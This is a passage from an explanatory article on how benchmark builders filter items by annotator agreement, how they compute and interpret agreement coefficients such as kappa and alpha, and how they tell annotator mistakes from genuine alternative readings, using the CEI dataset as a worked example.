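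To measure the effect, Li compares the items kept with a member's vote to those kept when an outside model takes its place. Suppose the panel with the outside model keeps 100 items, and our model solves 40 of them. When our model votes instead, five items that it solves drop out and five that it fails come in. It now solves 35 out of 100. In general:

own-vote penalty = (*e* × *s* + *l* × (1 − *s*)) / *n*

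Here *s* is the model's score on the items kept without its vote, *e* is the number of items that its vote adds, *l* is the number that its vote removes, and *n* is the number kept with its vote. In the example, the penalty is (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.05, or 5 points. No term can be negative, so a model can't gain from its own vote as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

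Li estimated the penalty from stored results on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A member lost 4.07 points on average with random panels of eight models, and 0.39 with panels of 96. When Li scored the members on a second version of the prompts, which had played no part in the selection, they still lost 1.24 points with panels of eight.

Filtering can also lower the scores of models related to those on the panel. When four of the eight panel members came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than they would have with a more varied panel. An older study of sets filtered against a single model, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), found a larger effect. Most models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the pretrained model they were built on.

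Arai and Ren may not have used a simple threshold, so Li's proof doesn't necessarily apply to DRInQ, and nobody has measured the penalty on that dataset. But if a model's disagreements with annotators were used in selecting the hard items, its score is probably lower as a result. A newer model that wasn't used in the selection can then look like a bigger improvement than it is.

### The case for clear items

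A good reason to filter by human agreement is that a wrong answer on a clear item is easier to interpret. Yoon and colleagues give this reason for leaving out borderline preferences. In their tests, GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have ignored, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. In one letter to a tenant screening company, a model compared the rental history section to "a salad bar at a donut convention", which would be hard to defend as a second reading of the situation. If the benchmark had included the disputed formatting styles, some of the errors would have been matters of taste, and a critic could have used them to dismiss the rest.

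When a model disagrees with the majority on an item with a 3–2 vote, it may have misunderstood the remark, chosen another plausible reading, or been right when the label was wrong. Accuracy falls on such items whatever the model's ability, as it did on the most divided items in ChaosNLI. A model that often fails where nearly everyone agrees has a problem, so a set of clear items makes a good minimum test.

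The defence doesn't extend to broader claims. Many real remarks are ambiguous, and a competent listener notices this and may ask what the speaker meant. A benchmark that removes ambiguous remarks can't test whether a model can do the same. Its scores measure how often a model finds the majority reading on items where most annotators agree.

### What to publish

A dataset builder who filters items should report how many entered and left each stage, including any cuts made before the vote. If models helped select the items, Li recommends naming those models, stating the selection rule and how it treats ties, keeping the models' answers to each item, and reporting their scores separately from those of other models.

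The builder should also publish the removed items, with their votes. Other researchers could then collect more votes on a sample, score models on the items that turn out to be clear, and put the results into the formula for Δ<sub>all</sub>. The files are small, and the builder has already paid for the votes.

Papers should also report scores separately for each level of agreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) breaks down its scores this way for a dataset in which five people labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on only about 25% of the turns, and a language model acting as a judge matched the most popular label more often when more people had chosen it. But the breakdown groups turns with three matching labels together with those with four, so readers can't see what a four-of-five rule would have kept. Separate results for 5–0,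 4–1 and 3–2 votes would let readers apply their own threshold.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a dataset in which six people rated how well 400 short messages described changes to software. All six gave the same rating for how well a message captured what had changed in only 8.5% of cases. Their ratings were at least two points apart, on a scale from 0 to 4, for nearly half of the messages.

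When builders also report how well people do at each level of agreement, they can underestimate people in the low-agreement group, as He and colleagues describe. Some items land in that group because one annotator made a mistake. The same mistake then lowers the human score there, while the model's answers had no effect on which items were included. The model can seem to outperform people for this reason alone, and so can a human annotator put in the model's place. Builders can avoid this by sorting the items with one set of votes and scoring them with another. With six annotators per item, He and colleagues used three for each job and averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three.

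## Measuring agreement and reading the coefficient

Many benchmark builders summarise their annotators' votes in a single coefficient, such as "kappa = 0.21", which compares how often the annotators agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance. Very different sets of votes can produce the same coefficient, because it also depends on how common each label is and on which items the builder included.

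### Two annotators

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50, so they agree on 70%.

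Two people who ignored the utterances and picked labels at random would agree half the time with two labels and a quarter of the time with four. Chance agreement is higher when one label is very common. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), calculates that two annotators who each use the first of two labels 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

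Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*A<sub>o</sub>* − *A<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *A<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *A<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *A<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. As before, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance predicts. In the example, one annotator chose "statement" for 30 utterances and the other for 40, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, well below the observed agreement of 70%.

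### Larger panels and near misses

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any number of annotators, provided that every item receives the same number of votes. It measures agreement on an item by the share of pairs of votes that match. If an item has *c* votes, of which *n*<sub>1</sub> are for the first label, *n*<sub>2</sub> for the second, and so on, then

agreement on the item = (*n*<sub>1</sub>(*n*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + *n*<sub>2</sub>(*n*<sub>2</sub> − 1) + …) / (*c*(*c* − 1))

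A 4–1 vote scores (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and a 3–2 vote scores 0.4. *A<sub>o</sub>* is the average score over all items. To get *A<sub>e</sub>*, we pool all the votes, square each label's share and add up the squares. Different people can vote on different items, because the formula doesn't use their identities.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>* / *D<sub>e</sub>*

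where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) works through a case in which two observers label ten units 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and six are 1. Two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44.2% of the time, and the observers differed 40% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095. They agreed on most units, but hardly more than chance would predict.

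Alpha also works with missing votes, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. A builder might give each pair of labels a distance, with anger closer to disgust than to joy. The result can depend heavily on those distances. Artstein and Poesio had annotators mark the stretch of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. The same annotations gave values of alpha from 0.12 to almost 1, depending on the measure of distance between two stretches.

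| Measure | When it fits | How it estimates chance |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A first look at the votes | It doesn't |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two annotators label every item | From each annotator's own use of the labels |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more annotators, with equal numbers of votes per item | From the pooled votes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Uneven numbers of votes, or labels that can be nearly right | From the pooled votes and the chosen distances |

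For plain categories and complete data, alpha and Fleiss's kappa are nearly identical.

### How CEI collected its votes

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out how a speaker feels. It uses 300 invented scenes, each with a few sentences of context, a speaker, a listener and an ambiguous remark. There are 60 scenes for each of five types of indirect speech: sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression, and deflection, where the speaker avoids a topic. Annotators choose the speaker's main emotion from joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation, and rate how pleasant, how energetic and how in control the speaker feels. Chun and colleagues dropped no scenes after the vote, but they had already cut 600 drafts to 300 for quality, clarity and balance.

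The annotators were 15 undergraduates on one course at Kenyon College, who did the work as a graded assignment after two 20-minute training sessions. A different group of three students labelled all 60 scenes of each type, such as sarcasm or deflection, so each scene has three votes. The students had no practice round with feedback, but Chun and colleagues cite the two to four sentences of explanation that students wrote for every scene as a sign of engagement. However, the median time per scene was about a minute, which is very little time to read the scene, make five judgements and write several sentences.

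Chun and colleagues checked the quality of the votes in four stages. Software rejected incomplete records, then flagged votes that looked careless, such as those cast in under three seconds or pairing joy with a very unpleasant rating. It flagged 2.6% of the votes, and the team excluded nobody. They then calculated kappa and picked out scenes for which all three students chose different emotions or gave widely differing ratings. Finally, a trained reviewer settled the difficult cases, a step known as adjudication.

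### Working out CEI's kappa

All three students agreed on 43 scenes, two of the three agreed on 163, and all three differed on 94. A unanimous scene contains three matching pairs of votes, a two-to-one scene contains one, and a three-way split contains none. That makes 43 × 3 + 163 = 292 matching pairs out of 900, or 32.4%.

Chun and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.21. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement this implies:

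*A<sub>e</sub>* = (*A<sub>o</sub>* − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.324 − 0.21) / 0.79 = 0.145

If all eight emotions were equally popular, chance agreement would be 12.5%, so the students spread their votes fairly evenly. The low kappa therefore reflects real disagreement about the scenes rather than one label being unusually common.

Agreement also varied between the types of speech:

| Type of scene | Fleiss's kappa | 95% interval |
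|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.34 |
| Passive aggression | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| Strategic politeness | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Mixed signals | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Deflection | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Chun and colleagues conclude that deflection is the hardest type, which is plausible, since a speaker who changes the subject is trying to hide something. But a different group of three students labelled each type, so the low figure for deflection could equally be due to the group that labelled it. Individual students matched the gold label on anywhere from 45% to 82% of their scenes. The intervals don't account for this variation between students, because Chun and colleagues calculated them by resampling only the scenes.

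They defend the design by saying that each kappa then describes a consistent set of raters, but Fleiss's kappa doesn't require one. If each student had labelled 12 scenes of every type, the workload would have been the same and all 15 students would have contributed to each kappa.

The overall kappa of 0.21 is also higher than the average of the five, 0.18. A trio that often chose anger, for example, would have high chance agreement within its own type. Chun and colleagues pooled the types, which would make anger less common overall and lower the chance agreement. Differences between types, or between trios, therefore raise the pooled kappa somewhat, even though they have nothing to do with telling one scene from another.

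### How the split scenes got a gold label

In 206 scenes, at least two students chose the same emotion, and it became the gold label. The other 94 had no majority, so the reviewer considered whether the students at least agreed that the feeling was unpleasant, and whether one of them had misread the context. If neither settled the label, the reviewer chose the emotion that best fitted the ratings and marked the scene as ambiguous. In one of the 94 scenes, a person whose sibling is skipping dinner duty yet again says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." The students chose sadness, surprise and joy, and the reviewer chose sadness because of the resentment building up in the scene.

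The reported numbers don't match this procedure. The reviewer was supposed to see every three-way split, which would mean at least 94 scenes, but Chun and colleagues say the reviewer examined all 47 flagged scenes. They also mention written notes on 72 scenes, all in three of the five types. The 47 may be a mistake, since it is exactly half of 94. If it is right, at least 47 scenes received a gold label without a majority or a review.

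Nearly a third of CEI's gold labels rest on one person's choice between competing readings. In their guidelines, the students describe a scene where a relative responds to a career change with "That's brave", and explain that trust, fear and surprise are all defensible. The benchmark still gives every scene a single correct emotion, and its human baseline comes from the same votes.

### What CEI's disagreement consists of

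Chun and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the scenes, not from careless work. They found that in 38 of the 94 splits, all three students gave ratings on the same side of the pleasant–unpleasant scale, and they say random disagreement would not produce this. But it could, because CEI's scenes are mostly unpleasant, and in 34 of those 38 cases all three ratings were on the unpleasant side. If 71% of all ratings were unpleasant, three ratings drawn at random would all be unpleasant 36% of the time, which matches the 34 of 94 observed. They don't report the share of unpleasant ratings, so readers can't check whether the students agreed more often than chance would predict.

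They also arranged the emotions in a circle, following the psychologist Robert Plutchik, and found that 31.4% of the 608 disagreeing pairs involved neighbouring emotions, compared with the 28.6% expected by chance. A gap of that size would arise by luck about one time in eight, even if all the pairs were independent.

The students often named different emotions, but they shared some sense of how pleasant the speaker felt. The paper's best evidence for this is the consistency of the pleasantness ratings across all 300 scenes. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes, was 0.40 for pleasantness and about 0.20 for energy and control.

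Unclear instructions may explain part of the rest. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that an introductory overview referred to the listener's emotion and the detailed guidelines to the speaker's. The detailed guidelines also define trust as "confidence in the speaker", which makes more sense as something a listener feels. In one sarcasm scene, a waiter spills a latte over a customer's new laptop and the customer says "I hope you're not expecting another tip for that." All three students chose fear, which fits the waiter much better than the customer.

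The unanimous vote on that scene raises CEI's kappa, but the gold label is probably wrong, so a model that labels the customer angry is marked wrong. Chun and colleagues found that models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15%, although the students agreed most there. They attribute this to failures in how models process sarcasm. If the three students who labelled sarcasm sometimes labelled the listener instead of the speaker, models would also score badly for answering the question they were asked.

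### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

Chun and colleagues call a kappa of 0.21 "fair". The word comes from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which is popular in medicine and labels 0.2 to 0.4 "fair" and 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate". Computational linguists have usually followed a stricter convention, under which anything below 0.67 is suspect and good data has a kappa of at least 0.8.

The stricter thresholds go back to Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, in which researchers code texts such as newspaper articles and look for relationships between the codes. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) recounts Krippendorff's observation that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8, because random coding errors obscure the relationship between the variables. The 0.8 threshold was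 thus a rule of thumb for one kind of research, and it assumed that the errors were random.

Carletta introduced thresholds for interpreting agreement to computational linguistics in 1996. Researchers in the field were using several incompatible measures, and Carletta mainly wanted them to adopt kappa so that they could compare results. Carletta reports the convention that values above 0.8 are good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. The article also includes Krippendorff's warning that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used, and Carletta adds that discourse may be harder to code than newspaper topics.

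Many later researchers used the numbers without heeding the warning. Reviewing the first decade, Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff had offered the 0.67 boundary very cautiously and later came to regard even 0.8 as a low standard. In their own projects, only values above 0.8 had ensured annotation of reasonable quality, so they recommend 0.8 to anyone who must have a threshold. But they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, and they don't think journals should require 0.8, because some useful collections of discourse data had reached only about 0.7. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing a measure, James (2026) reports similar doubts about fixed thresholds for subjective tasks and advises publishing confidence intervals.

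A further reason not to apply 0.8 mechanically to a benchmark is that kappa measures how well single votes agree, while a gold label usually combines several. Suppose that 80% of people choose the more popular of two labels on every item, and that each label is the popular one on half the items. Two people then agree 68% of the time, and kappa is only 0.36. But if two separate panels of five each labelled the items by majority vote, their labels would match 89% of the time, for a kappa of 0.78. Gold labels can therefore be fairly repeatable even when kappa is low. This applies little to CEI, where each panel had three people and often produced no majority.

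### When one label dominates

Kappa can also be close to zero when annotators agree almost all the time. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two native speakers per country check each candidate item for *XL-SafetyBench*, a benchmark of safety and cultural sensitivity covering ten countries. The annotators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a native speaker would plausibly write the request. Average agreement ranged from 92.7% to 98.1% across the questions. Because both annotators said yes to more than 90% of items, kappa fell towards zero, so Choi and colleagues reported percentage agreement for these questions instead.

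They describe the drop as a well-known artifact of kappa. Artstein and Poesio consider such low values justified, because annotators who approve everything without reading would agree just as often. The annotators need to show that they can agree on the rare label. The table illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical items, of which the annotators disagree on 60, 30 in each direction.

| Both accept | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
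|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 930 | 10 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 910 | 30 | 94% | 0.47 | 0.93 |

In the top row, the annotators never reject the same item, so we have no evidence that they can recognise a bad item. In the bottom row, each rejects 60 items, about half of which the other also rejects. When a label is rare, kappa is close to this proportion.

The last column shows AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and which James describes as more stable when labels are unbalanced. It stays near 0.94 throughout, which is a drawback here because the three pairs of annotators differ greatly in how well they identify bad items. A builder in this position can publish the four counts: both yes, both no, and each kind of disagreement.

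Choi and colleagues discarded any item that either annotator rejected, so a bad item got through only if both missed it. This is a sensible precaution when neither annotator is reliable alone. Kappa still matters for judging how many bad items both might have missed, because high agreement on the good items isn't enough to judge that.

### Kappa after a filter

Removing contested items before calculating kappa raises the figure without any improvement in the annotators. If Chun and colleagues had dropped the 94 three-way splits from CEI, the same 292 matching pairs would have come from 618 pairs instead of 900, raising agreement to 47%. With chance agreement still at 14.5%, kappa would be 0.38. If they had kept only the 43 unanimous scenes, kappa would be 1.

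A four-of-five rule like DRInQ's sets a minimum for kappa. Each remaining item has an agreement of at least 0.6, the value for a 4–1 vote. If the annotators use five answer positions equally often, chance agreement is 0.2, so kappa is at least (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. If half the remaining items are unanimous, kappa is 0.75.

Annotators who never read the items could still show good agreement if kappa is computed only on the items that pass the agreement rule. When five annotators choose at random among five options, kappa across all items is about zero. But at least four of them agree by luck on 3.4% of the items, and kappa on those items is 0.52. With enough random answers, a builder could assemble a benchmark of any size with "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

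For multiple-choice items, the builder must also decide what counts as the same label on different items. Suppose again that half the remaining items are unanimous, but that the builder classifies answers by type, such as "the comment written for this scene" or "the literal reading", instead of by position. If the comment written for the scene gets 67% of the votes and the other four types share the rest, chance agreement rises from 20% to about 48%, and kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.62 even though the votes are identical.

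Kappa calculated after the filter mostly reflects the filter's effect, so a builder who reports it should also give the figure from before the filter, which measures how well people agree on the task.

### Random and patterned disagreement

Two datasets with the same kappa can also differ in the kind of mistakes their annotators made. Reidsma and Carletta studied this with artificial data, for which they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels and one feature that helped predict the label. They then simulated annotators who made errors, producing 200 versions of the labels with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the annotators' labels and once against the true ones.

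Random annotation errors did little harm. They contained no pattern for the network to learn, so it often learned the real relationship even when kappa was low. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because it was sometimes right where the annotator was wrong.

The result was different when the simulated annotators overused one label. The network learned this habit along with the real relationship between the feature and the label, and repeating the habit raised its score on the test items. Its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy when kappa fell below a threshold, which was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly. With a moderate or strong relationship, accuracy was already inflated at kappa values that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could be inflated even above 0.8.

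Reidsma and Carletta give the example of "Yeah" in a conversation, which can signal agreement or just show that the person is listening. An annotator may lean towards one of these labels throughout. A pragmatics benchmark could have the same problem if its annotators tended to take indirect remarks literally.

The network in the simulation learned from the same annotators who labelled its test, but language models are often tested on benchmarks whose labels they never trained on, so the result doesn't carry over exactly. A language model can still share the annotators' habit for other reasons, such as training on data from similar people, which would raise its score in the same way. Random errors in the gold labels, by contrast, tend to lower the score of any model that interprets the items well.

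To look for patterns in disagreement, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether one person's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement isn't just noise. The check can miss a pattern when there are few such items, and it can't detect a habit that all the annotators share. CEI's guidelines may have created such a habit with the rule that students equally torn between two emotions should choose the more negative. Students who follow this rule agree more often, which raises kappa, and a model that favours negative emotions also scores higher against their labels.

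## Telling annotators' mistakes from second readings

An annotator who misread a scene and one who understood it differently can cast the same vote. A builder should correct the mistake, but a second reading is a reason to drop the item or accept more than one answer. Some projects leave the decision to a reviewer, as CEI did for scenes where its annotators split, but the reviewer's reading is only one more opinion. The builder can get better evidence by asking annotators for more than a single vote, or by comparing how each of them votes across many items.

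### Asking the same person again

Suppose that 60% of the votes on "Don't you feel cold?" are for a request and 40% are for concern. It may be that six in ten readers are sure it is a request and the others are equally sure it is concern, or that every reader is torn and has a 60% chance of choosing "request" on any given day. Two people would agree 52% of the time in both cases (0.6² + 0.4²), so we can't tell from a single round of votes which is true.

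A second round of voting can separate annotators who are sure of their reading from those who are torn. Readers who are sure will repeat their answers a month later, while torn readers will do so only 52% of the time. If all five members of a split panel repeat their votes, the remark probably has two groups of readers who are sure of different readings, because five torn readers would all repeat their votes only 4% of the time.

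Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, combine this stability within a person with agreement between people:

| | People repeat their own answers | People change their own answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Different people agree** | The item is straightforward | Systematic errors, or a change in values over time |
| **Different people disagree** | Varied perspectives that may be equally valid | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor |

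The top right cell should be rare, since people who keep changing their minds would agree with each other only by chance. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that it might occur when public attitudes shift between the two rounds, as they did with the #MeToo movement. A builder would expect to find second readings in the bottom left cell.

The bottom right cell is less helpful because it combines careless readers with careful ones who are undecided between two readings. Someone who clicks at random between two options repeats their answer half the time, and a careful reader who leans 60 to 40 does so only slightly more often. To tell which of them had read the scene, a builder would need to ask about its facts, such as who is sitting by the window.

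The table's account of what the four combinations mean is a hypothesis, which Abercrombie and colleagues published with a plan for testing it. They had little evidence to draw on. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, they found only 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their own judgements, and over half of those were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out how long the annotators had waited before labelling again. The wait matters because people asked again in the same session may remember their answers. Two papers compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. Abercrombie and colleagues planned to wait two weeks.

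A stable answer can also be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an annotator may consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. In their example, people rating chatbot answers may take "helpful" to mean either informative or emotionally supportive. CEI's instructions could have produced the same problem. A student who always labelled the listener's emotion instead of the speaker's would have given stable answers, and the resulting disagreement would have counted in the table as a difference of perspective.

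Researchers can use a second round of labelling to find and remove inconsistent annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on ratings of how harmful various prompts were, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts. The inconsistent annotators' ratings therefore leaned in a particular direction rather than cancelling out as noise. Removing such annotators may improve the labels if they had no real opinion, but if they were torn between two readings, it leaves a panel of people who find the remark clearer than most readers do.

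### Asking for reasons

An annotator's stated reason can show why a vote was wrong. For example, an annotator who explains that the host is offering to turn on the heater has mistaken the guest for the host.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset around such reasons. They took 500 items from ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 votes per item, in which people judge whether a statement follows from a short text. Four annotators gave each item one or more labels and explained each label in a sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

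Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation. One text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. The four annotators used all three labels:

| Label | Explanation | What happened in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | All four rejected it, including its writer |
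| Contradicts | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | Its writer and one other rejected it, and two accepted it |
| Neither (two annotators) | The text gives only a lowest price | All four accepted both explanations |

The two-to-one-to-one vote alone would have suggested that the item was ambiguous. The explanations show that the "follows" label was a slip and that the annotator who chose "contradicts" overlooked the words "as low as". The builder can therefore defend "neither" as the gold label by pointing to the text.

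The annotators attached 878 different labels to the 500 items and withdrew 129 of them (15%) when they reviewed their own work, which lowered the average from 1.76 labels per item to 1.50. Most of the variety therefore remained after the self-review. If Weber-Genzel and colleagues had required at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation, the average would have been 1.28. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the self-review and to 0.69 after the peer review, but some increase was inevitable because the reviews removed labels that people disagreed about.

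A low vote count is also a poor way to identify mistakes in this dataset. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 labels with the least support were errors by the self-review standard. That standard favours the four annotators somewhat, since a label that several of them gave counts as an error only if all of them withdraw it. Still, at least one annotator stood by each of the other 65 labels after a month. Ranking the labels by the other annotators' judgements of the explanations did better, with 47 errors among the top 100.

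Self-review also has weaknesses. The annotators saw each other's explanations before judging their own, so some may have given up a good reading because three colleagues hadn't thought of it. In the preprint example, the annotator who chose "contradicts" withdrew an explanation that two others accepted. Others may have confidently repeated a mistake. The method works best when a reason refers to something in the text, as it does here. When the meaning is implied, an annotator might write only "it sounds sarcastic to me", which nobody can check.

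The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. A builder could save time by asking for reasons only on items with split votes, though this would miss unanimous mistakes.

### Letting annotators accept several answers

Most benchmarks ask for the single best reading, which hides whether an annotator also found another one acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects LLM judges, language models that rate the output of other AI systems. Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it matches human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues argue that both people and judges should mark every rating that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set, rather than choose only one.

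Suppose that readers are asked about two remarks, and that people who accept both readings choose evenly between them when they have to pick one:

| | Remark A | Remark B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "request" | 60% | 20% |
| Accept only "concern" | 40% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 80% |
| Vote "request" when they must choose one | 60% | 60% |

The forced votes are identical, although on remark B everyone accepts "request" and 80% also accept "concern". Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced votes unless the instructions say what to do when an annotator accepts more than one reading, for example by adding a "both" option and explaining when to use it. More votes don't help, because they only measure the 60% more precisely.

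A model that accepts both readings of remark B but happens to choose "concern" loses a point, even though most readers agree with it. A second model that also accepts both but happens to choose "request" will look better at understanding people, though the two models differ only in how they break ties. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges picked for best matching forced human choices performed up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared eight judges, the judge that ranked first on a toxicity task by the response-set standard ranked seventh when people had to choose one answer.

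These losses are measured against the standard that Guerdan and colleagues prefer, so they won't persuade someone who thinks the most natural reading is the right target. "Could reasonably apply" is also a lower bar than "most likely meant". A generous annotator might accept all three readings of the guest's words, as a request to close the window, an expression of concern and a literal question. The benchmark's builder then has to set another agreement threshold, the share of annotators who must accept a reading before it counts as acceptable.

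Response sets don't remove mistakes either. An annotator who missed the word "guest" will sincerely mark the wrong options as reasonable. The VariErr annotators could give several labels from the start, but they still withdrew 129 of their labels.

### Looking for two peaks in the ratings

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected judgements from 50 crowd workers on each of nearly 500 inference items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the disagreements could not be dismissed as noise. With 50 judgements per item, a researcher can examine how the answers are distributed as well as how widely they differ.

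This works best when people answer on a scale. Suppose 50 people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the guest wants the window closed. If they all find the remark somewhat suggestive, their ratings will form one peak around 60. If 30 of them hear a request and 20 hear concern, there may be one peak around 80 and another around 30. The average is 60 in both cases, but in the second hardly anyone gave a rating near it. The CommitmentBank passage about Carolyn and the borrowed book had this pattern even with eight ratings, most of them near the two ends of the scale.

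Spread alone isn't enough to identify two readings. If the ratings around each peak have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of all 50 will be about 26. Fifty people who moved the slider at random would produce about 29. To tell these apart, a builder can fit both a single bell curve and a combination of two to some of the ratings, then see which better predicts the rest. Leaving some out matters because two curves can always fit the ratings used to fit them at least as well as one.

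Two peaks in the ratings can still come from a misunderstanding. If a fifth of the raters think that 100 means "certainly not", they will create a second peak on every item where the scene leaves no doubt. The builder can find these raters by checking those items, since people with a real second reading should agree with everyone else there.

### Estimating each annotator's habits

Some annotators use a label too freely, and a majority vote gives their use of it the same weight as anyone else's. Dawid and Skene proposed a model to correct for this in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979). In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) describe it as the first such model they know of.

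The method assumes that every item has one true label and that, given that label, annotators answer independently. Each annotator has a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label, such as how often that person answers "request" when the true label is "concern". Neither the true labels nor the tables are known, so the method repeatedly estimates each from the other.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label 20 remarks:

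| Number of remarks | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | request | request | request | request |
| 4 | concern | concern | concern | concern |
| 3 | request | concern | concern | concern |
| 3 | concern | request | concern | concern |
| 2 | request | request | concern | request |

We start by treating the majority labels as true, which gives ten requests and ten expressions of concern. Next we estimate each annotator's habits. On the ten requests, Ana and Ben always answered "request", and Cleo did so eight times. On the ten expressions of concern, Ana and Ben each answered "request" three times, and Cleo never did.

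We then use these habits to reconsider the two remarks in the last row. For each possible truth, we multiply how common it is by the probability of each person's answer:

request: 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.100

concern: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.045

The probability of "request" is 0.100 / 0.145 = 69%. When we re-estimate the annotators' habits, we therefore count each of these remarks as 0.69 of a request and 0.31 of an expression of concern. Our estimates then show Cleo as more accurate and the other two as more inclined to answer "request", so the probability of "request" falls to 53%, 43%, 36% and eventually towards zero over successive rounds. The final label is "concern", although two of the three annotators said "request".

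By the end, Ana and Ben each label five of the 12 expressions of concern "request". If they did so independently, they would both choose "request" on about two of the 12, and they did so on two. The votes fit the theory that Ana and Ben overuse "request", but they don't prove it, because Ana and Ben may have noticed something in those two remarks that Cleo missed.

Paun and colleagues compared six models of this type on four datasets. Models that allowed for differences between annotators generally did better, although those that estimated each person separately could overfit, fitting chance patterns in the data as if they were habits. With five labels, each annotator's table of habits has 20 independent numbers. DRInQ has about 66 votes per annotator on its 819 items, or roughly three for each number. One remedy is to pull each person's estimates towards the group average. Another is to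 use a simpler model called MACE, which estimates how often each annotator answers seriously and which labels they favour when they don't.

Before estimating annotators' habits on multiple-choice items, a builder would also have to classify the options by type, such as "literal" and "indirect", instead of by position.

### When agreement misleads

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter use this kind of model to argue that high agreement between annotators is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. It isn't necessary because a majority can be reliable even when annotators often disagree. If 21 annotators each choose correctly between two equally common labels 70% of the time, kappa is only 0.16, but the majority is right 97% of the time.

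High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, because annotators can share a mistake, as CEI's students probably did when all three chose "fear" for the customer with the ruined laptop. A model of annotators' habits may not fix this, because if every annotator makes the same mistake on the same items, the model has no accurate annotator to compare them with.

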